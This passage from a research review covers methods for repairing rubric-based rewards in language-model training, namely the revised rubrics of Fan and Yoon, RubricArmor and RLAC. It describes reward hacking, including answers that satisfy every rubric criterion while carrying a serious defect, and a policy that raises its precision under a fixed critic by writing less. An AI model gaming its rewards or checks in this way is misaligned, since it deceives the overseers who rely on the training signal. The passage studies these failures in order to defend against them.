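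A new model trained on the final version of Fan and Yoon's revised rubric scored only 9.04, so the revised rubric was not simply a better one. The score may have been low because the revisions had followed one policy's changing mistakes. Fan and Yoon used one seed per configuration and didn't ask judges to compare whole answers without criteria.

### Finding the missing criteria

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's omissions before training begins. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only the city. An answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, searches for such cases in a loop:

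1. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A third model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. It mostly makes criteria more precise. On one set of prompts, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

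Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt scored the better answer higher 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for RubricArmor's rubrics. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer. A written answer lets the system check that the defect escapes the rubric.

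They then trained three small policies on 2,000 chat prompts. This table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared whole answers.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubric | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

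Of the repairs discussed here, this one has the most relevant evidence about omissions in general chat, because the AlpacaEval judge didn't use the training rubrics. But its advantage over the next-best method almost disappears for Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues call the result indirect evidence of less hacking, since they didn't measure how often the policies exploited each rubric. The loop can also address only defects that its attacker can find and its judge can recognise. A verifier can still misapply a clear criterion during training, although more precise wording may make that less likely.

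### A critic instead of a list

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, do without a fixed list. A second model, the critic, reads each answer and names one requirement that it probably fails, such as a claim in a biography that looks wrong. An external validator then checks only that claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0, and otherwise the policy earns 1. Both models keep training, so in theory the process solves

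$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the requirement $c$ that the critic chose. A perfect critic would find an error whenever there was one, so this would amount to an all-or-nothing reward without the cost of checking everything.

RLAC raised Qwen3-8B's factual precision on eight-sentence biographies from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. RLAC's biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts than that method's (24.3 against 25.1) but also fewer incorrect ones (3.0 against 3.8).

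The critic has to keep learning. With Qwen3-4B, training with a fixed critic gave a precision of 82.5 percent, slightly above the 81.7 percent with a learning critic. But the policy achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while training with the learning critic raised the number to 21.6.

RLAC can catch errors that a checklist omits, but only if the validator can check them. The critic can pick any claim in a biography and isn't limited to a fixed list, but it can't flag a true claim as irrelevant or the prose as dull. RLAC also doesn't correct the validator's mistakes. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell below its starting level. In the biography experiment, FActScore was used both as the validator and to produce the test results, so there was no independent evaluation.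 Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but they tested it only on factual text and programming.
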